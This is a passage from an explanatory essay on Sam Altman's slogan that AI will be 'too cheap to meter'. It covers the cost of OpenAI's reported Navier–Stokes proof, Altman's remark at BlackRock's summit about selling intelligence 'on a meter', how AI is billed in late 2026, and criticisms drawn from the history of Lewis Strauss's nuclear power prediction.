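The most expensive single task Altman has described is the proof OpenAI published in September 2026 as a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group of about 10,000 agents reached the result about 88 hours after the project began. It also reports that work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens, which is more than OpenAI's heaviest user uses in a month.

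*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) provides a rough check on Altman's figure of about $10 million. Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share is $6.5 million. Altman's figure is plausible because OpenAI used a more capable model than Astra and Willison's calculation leaves out the text the agents read.

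In the October interview that Huxiu translated, Altman then bet that a year after the proof, OpenAI would be able to reproduce it for about $100,000, a hundredth of the original cost. He expected the models to be smarter and OpenAI to be better at organising them. Nobody can settle the bet before September 2027. Even then it will be hard to judge, because newer models may have learned from the published proof, and repeating a known proof is easier than finding it.

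People who believe the slogan can cite this case as evidence that costs are falling even faster than the tenfold rule predicts. A result that no mathematician had reached cost $10 million in 2026 and may soon cost as much as a luxury car. Altman said later proofs were already much cheaper on average, because the first one included the cost of learning how to run so many agents together.

Sceptics can cite the same $10 million as evidence that the best AI is becoming more expensive. Altman said in the interview that a few years ago it was hard to usefully spend more than a dollar of computing on one problem. The amount worth spending has since grown about ten-million-fold, and he said it was still growing exponentially. OpenAI's mathematics research has used several hundred million dollars of computing in total. If the bet succeeds, OpenAI may well spend the savings on harder problems.

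Both readings fit the facts because they concern different customers. Someone who wants a letter translated needs a fixed level of ability, and the price of that keeps falling, but a company that wants to beat a rival needs more ability than the rival has. Altman gave the example of two competitors, one able to spend $10,000 on computing for a job and the other $100,000, and said the outcome was obvious. If prices fell tenfold, both companies could buy ten times as much computing, and the richer one would still win.

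## The remark about selling intelligence on a meter, and the slogan as a warning

Altman made his most widely mocked remark about metering on 11 March 2026, in an interview in which he also repeated the slogan. He was speaking in Washington at the 2026 Infrastructure Summit, which the asset manager BlackRock hosted for policymakers, executives and union leaders. His interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, runs BlackRock's infrastructure business and, as Gizmodo pointed out, sits on OpenAI's board.

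### What Altman said and what people heard

Ogunlesi asked what OpenAI was spending its money on. Two weeks earlier, the company had raised $110 billion, about four times as much as the largest public share offering until then. According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman answered that infrastructure was one of the hardest parts of the business because OpenAI needed so much of it and had to commit so far ahead. He said the company did things that looked odd, such as selling advertisements and building before it had the revenue, because it believed in "abundance of intelligence". He wanted to make intelligence too cheap to meter, which he called "an old phrase from the energy industry that didn't quite work". He said the next generation would have access to as many geniuses as they needed and would not think about it.

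Altman mentioned the meter about a minute and a half later, when Ogunlesi asked why he often said that computing power is revenue. Altman replied that the business of every AI company would "look like selling tokens". He said bigger models and longer reasoning would cost more, and someday a customer might spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem. He saw "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", which people would "buy from us on a meter" and use for whatever they liked.

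Altman then described the effects of too little computing power. OpenAI would be unable to meet demand, or AI would become so expensive that mostly the rich could buy it, or society would decide centrally which uses to supply. He thought such central decisions almost always went badly, and that the best answer was to "flood the market".

The next day the X account Chief Nerd posted a video clip with only the sentence about the meter as its text. The post left out the slogan, the warning about the rich and the wish to flood the market. The Poke's *Ultra tech bro Sam Altman wants to put all ‘intelligence’ behind a paywall* collected the replies, many of them furious. The quotation circulated again on 25 May, as Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* shows.

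Some longer accounts included the slogan but reversed the order of Altman's remarks. Gizmodo quoted the meter remark first and wrote that Altman "expanded on this idea" with his remarks about abundance. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, also put the slogan immediately after the meter remark. That order makes Altman seem to propose a meter and then soften it with a promise. In the transcript, he gives abundance as the aim and mentions the meter in an answer about revenue. The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) did quote the passage about scarcity at length.

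### Whether the two statements conflict

Taken literally, the slogan and the remark about a meter conflict, because nobody meters a good that is too cheap to meter. They could both hold if OpenAI needs a meter while computing power is scarce and will drop it once there is plenty. Altman complained at the summit that OpenAI was always short of capacity. But he also said "we see a future" when he introduced the meter, so he was not just describing 2026.

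The looser meaning of the slogan, that AI becomes very cheap but companies still bill for it, fits better. Many people in rich countries pay for tap water by the litre, but few think about the cost of a glass. Altman said something similar about seven weeks later at a conference held by the payments company Stripe. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), he says he would like OpenAI to "supply an intelligence meter" and would be happy with low profit margins forever if the business was huge and growing fast.

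In the same conversation, Altman called demand for intelligence at a low enough price "effectively uncapped". If he is right, the slogan would be hard to fulfill literally. Without a charge for use, people would ask for more computing than OpenAI could ever build, and the company would have to ration it with limits or queues. Even a very low price per token discourages the least valuable uses.

Altman's argument about the rich is sound but incomplete. If demand grows and supply does not, either prices rise or somebody has to ration, and more data centres would ease both problems. But even abundant supply would not make access equal. Altman expects some customers who can spend billions on one problem and others who can spend $20, and the first group will still get more.

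### How companies bill for AI in late 2026

Companies in late 2026 use free access, flat rates and meters side by side.

| Product | Charge | What one more task costs the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Free version of ChatGPT | None | Nothing, up to a limit |
| Monthly subscriptions | Flat rate | Nothing, up to a limit |
| Direct access to models for developers and companies | Per token | The price of the tokens |
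| Some large OpenAI contracts | Per completed task | The agreed price, if the AI succeeds |

The free and flat-rate products come closest to the slogan, but they still have usage limits. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, ran long coding tasks on $200-a-month subscriptions until it hit their limits. By then it had used tokens that would have cost $8,000 at Anthropic's metered prices and $14,000 at OpenAI's. So a subscriber can get tokens worth up to 40 or 70 times the subscription price, but the supplier still has to count them to enforce the limits.

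Futurism quotes a Reddit user who concludes that AI companies are "massively subsidizing" flat-rate plans and can't keep it up. SemiAnalysis's figures don't prove that, because they use list prices, which may be well above what the tokens cost to produce, and because most subscribers probably stay far below the limit. If many people started running agents all day, though, companies would have to raise the flat rate or tighten the limits. *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) connected the price tiers that OpenAI introduced in September with the cost of offering always-on assistants.

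Metered customers, by contrast, risk unexpectedly large bills. Futurism also repeats an Axios report that the finance chief of an unnamed company accidentally ran up half a billion dollars in fees for Anthropic's Claude in one month.

Suppliers have been trying to move business customers away from counting tokens. In July, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that companies would soon stop tracking token costs closely, and that within 12 months their IT teams would focus more on paying for outcomes (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI already lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request.

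OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to favor measuring cost per task, because they charge more per token than many rivals. They argue that a cheap model may need more attempts, time or human checking to get a good result. 张, in *OpenAI、Anthropic推出新指标*, describes the argument as an attempt to defend high prices during a price war. It can still be right, since customers end up paying the cost per task.

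Customers objected when OpenAI planned to drop token billing, and they had some reason to distrust a price per task. Suppose a task uses $2 of tokens on average, but anywhere from 50 cents to $10 in a particular case. A fixed price of $2 would shift that risk from the customer to OpenAI, which would gain if its model used fewer tokens. But only OpenAI knows the average, so it could charge $4 and the customer would find it hard to tell that this was twice the average.

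Under either arrangement, a customer who orders twice as many similar tasks pays about twice as much. A price per task or per success is still a charge for use, measured in a unit other than tokens. If the AI in this example succeeds four times in five, OpenAI must charge $2.50 per success to average the same $2 per attempt.

Even OpenAI's staff do not use AI as if it were too cheap to meter. Altman said in the October interview that OpenAI gives them a lot of computing power and plenty of freedom to use it, but ranking high in token use counts against an employee at promotion time unless the work is important (Huxiu).

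### The main criticisms

At the summit, Altman used the slogan to explain a record funding round to an audience that included infrastructure investors, which supports the complaint that it is a sales pitch for expensive infrastructure. In late 2025 a podcast host had asked him about reports that OpenAI had $13 billion in annual revenue and $1.4 trillion in planned spending on computing, which is more than a century of revenue at that rate. Quartz reports that Altman said revenue was well above $13 billion and offered to find a buyer for the host's shares. Gizmodo says that calling AI a utility hints at government subsidy. Altman has denied wanting any "government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (ITPro), though he has also said the government will probably end up as the insurer of last resort.

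Even if the slogan is a sales pitch, it could be true, and customers had already seen the price of a given level of AI fall steeply. Permanently low margins are also an odd thing to promise investors. Altman told Collison that big margins would be hard to keep because AI agents make it easy for customers to switch suppliers. That is a decent reason to expect low prices, but it makes it harder to see how OpenAI will pay for the data centres. *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, December 2026) reported that the company wanted employees to put short-term revenue ahead of adding users, which conflicts with the goal of making intelligence abundant worldwide.

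Disconnect objects to selling intelligence at all. It argues that chatbots are not intelligent, that relying on them makes people worse at thinking, and that technology companies will then "sell smarts back to us". It calls this "enclosing" intelligence, a word that recalls landowners fencing off common land. Many of the replies on X similarly complained that AI companies took people's writing and art to train their models without paying and now want to charge them for the result.

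The first step of Disconnect's argument looks weak after the Navier–Stokes proof, but the rest doesn't depend on it. The best reply is that enclosure takes something away, whereas a person who doesn't buy tokens can still think for themselves. Publishers and universities have also sold knowledge for centuries. These points count against the claim that a meter on AI is a meter on human thought, but they count less against the worry about dependence. Disconnect cites studies in which students who relied on chatbots retained less and did worse on tests. If that effect is large and lasting, people will need AI more as they use it, and easy switching between suppliers won't help someone who can't manage without AI. A low price also wouldn't settle the separate complaint about training data, because the writers would still not have been paid.

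Gizmodo instead objects that AI companies are responsible for "skyrocketing energy costs across the country", but gives no figures. Altman, who also gave no figures, said at the summit that data centres were "getting blamed" for higher electricity prices. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports this remark.

In principle, a data centre that needs new power plants and lines can raise everybody's bills if the utility spreads the cost over all its customers. If the grid has spare capacity, bills can fall instead, because a large new customer pays part of the fixed cost. A lot depends on the tariff, and a charge for capacity at peak times would make data centres pay for more of what they require. The industry says it will cover these costs, and Gizmodo acknowledges that companies have started to agree to do so. Where they do not, households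 pay for part of the AI through their electricity bills, and token prices understate its full cost.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) disputes an assumption that the slogan shares with Altman's essay *Three Observations*, which is that intelligence comes in amounts, so that a dollar can buy more or less of it. Brock borrows a test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that the amounts of a true quantity can be added as well as ranked. Lengths can be added, since two one-metre planks laid end to end make two metres. IQ does not meet the test because a score only places a person relative to an average, and someone with 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, where the steps are unequal. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four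 times as hard. The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects a single scale of intelligence in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026).

Much of the slogan still holds if Brock's objection is right. A meter for AI counts tokens, and a company can sell tokens without knowing how much intelligence is in them, just as a utility sells electricity without measuring how much comfort it brings. Studies of price at fixed capability also require only test scores, not amounts of intelligence. The objection does weaken Altman's claim that the cost of each "unit" of intelligence fell tenfold a year, because nobody has defined the unit. His GPT-4 example has a similar problem. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 on some tests and not on others, so whether it offered the same intelligence for less depends on the test.

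### The argument from history

People also use the phrase as a joke, which works because they know Strauss was wrong. Gizmodo called Altman "just the man to collect the bills" in a headline and suggested in the article that intelligence too cheap to meter sounds like "you get what you pay for". Power Magazine called its series on nuclear power *Too Dumb to Meter*. Altman's aside that the phrase "didn't quite work" shows he knows the history too.

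The joke implies that Altman's promise will fail because it resembles Strauss's, which failed. Strauss said "our children" would have unmetered electricity, but those children are now old and their electricity is still metered. Altman's wording is similar, but the conclusion follows only if his promise also shares what made Strauss's fail, which was mainly the cost of building reactors.

Altman's interest in his claim gives more reason for doubt than Strauss's did. Strauss wanted nuclear power to succeed because his agency ran the research, but he had no electricity to sell. Altman sells the product he makes promises about and needs investors to pay for it. But he knows what his product costs, whereas Strauss was talking about commercial plants that nobody had yet finished.

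Altman had much stronger price evidence than Strauss. Strauss had no running commercial plant to point to, and his own agency was much more cautious than he was, whereas Altman could cite several years of steep falls in the price of a given level of AI. Those falls may not continue, and Altman seemed aware of this at the summit, where he said he was "hoping for a miracle" in how efficiently models use power, to give OpenAI time to build.

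The resemblance is closest in fixed costs. Altman said he had never seen an industry that had to commit so much money so early, and OpenAI has signed 20-year agreements for power and land. If demand disappoints, somebody will still have to pay for those agreements, as electricity customers paid for overpriced reactors. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has already dropped a planned expansion in Texas because of financing problems. One important difference is that a reactor's output is limited by its size, while better software lets the same chips produce more answers. Altman told Collison that OpenAI would get "way more" out of each chip than he had expected.

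Fast-growing demand helps make each token cheap by spreading the cost of data centres over more of them, but it also keeps computing power scarce, which gives suppliers a reason to go on metering. Unmetered electricity would have faced a milder version of this problem, because a household can use only so much heat and light, while an AI agent can use another million tokens whenever its owner finds a task for it.

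The failure of Strauss's prediction is therefore a good reason to ask who will pay for the data centres, and to doubt that a low cost per answer means a low total bill. But it doesn't show how likely Altman is to be wrong, since it is a single case and people picked it because it failed. AOL dropped its hourly charges in the 1990s, and people rarely cite that as a lesson about technological promises.
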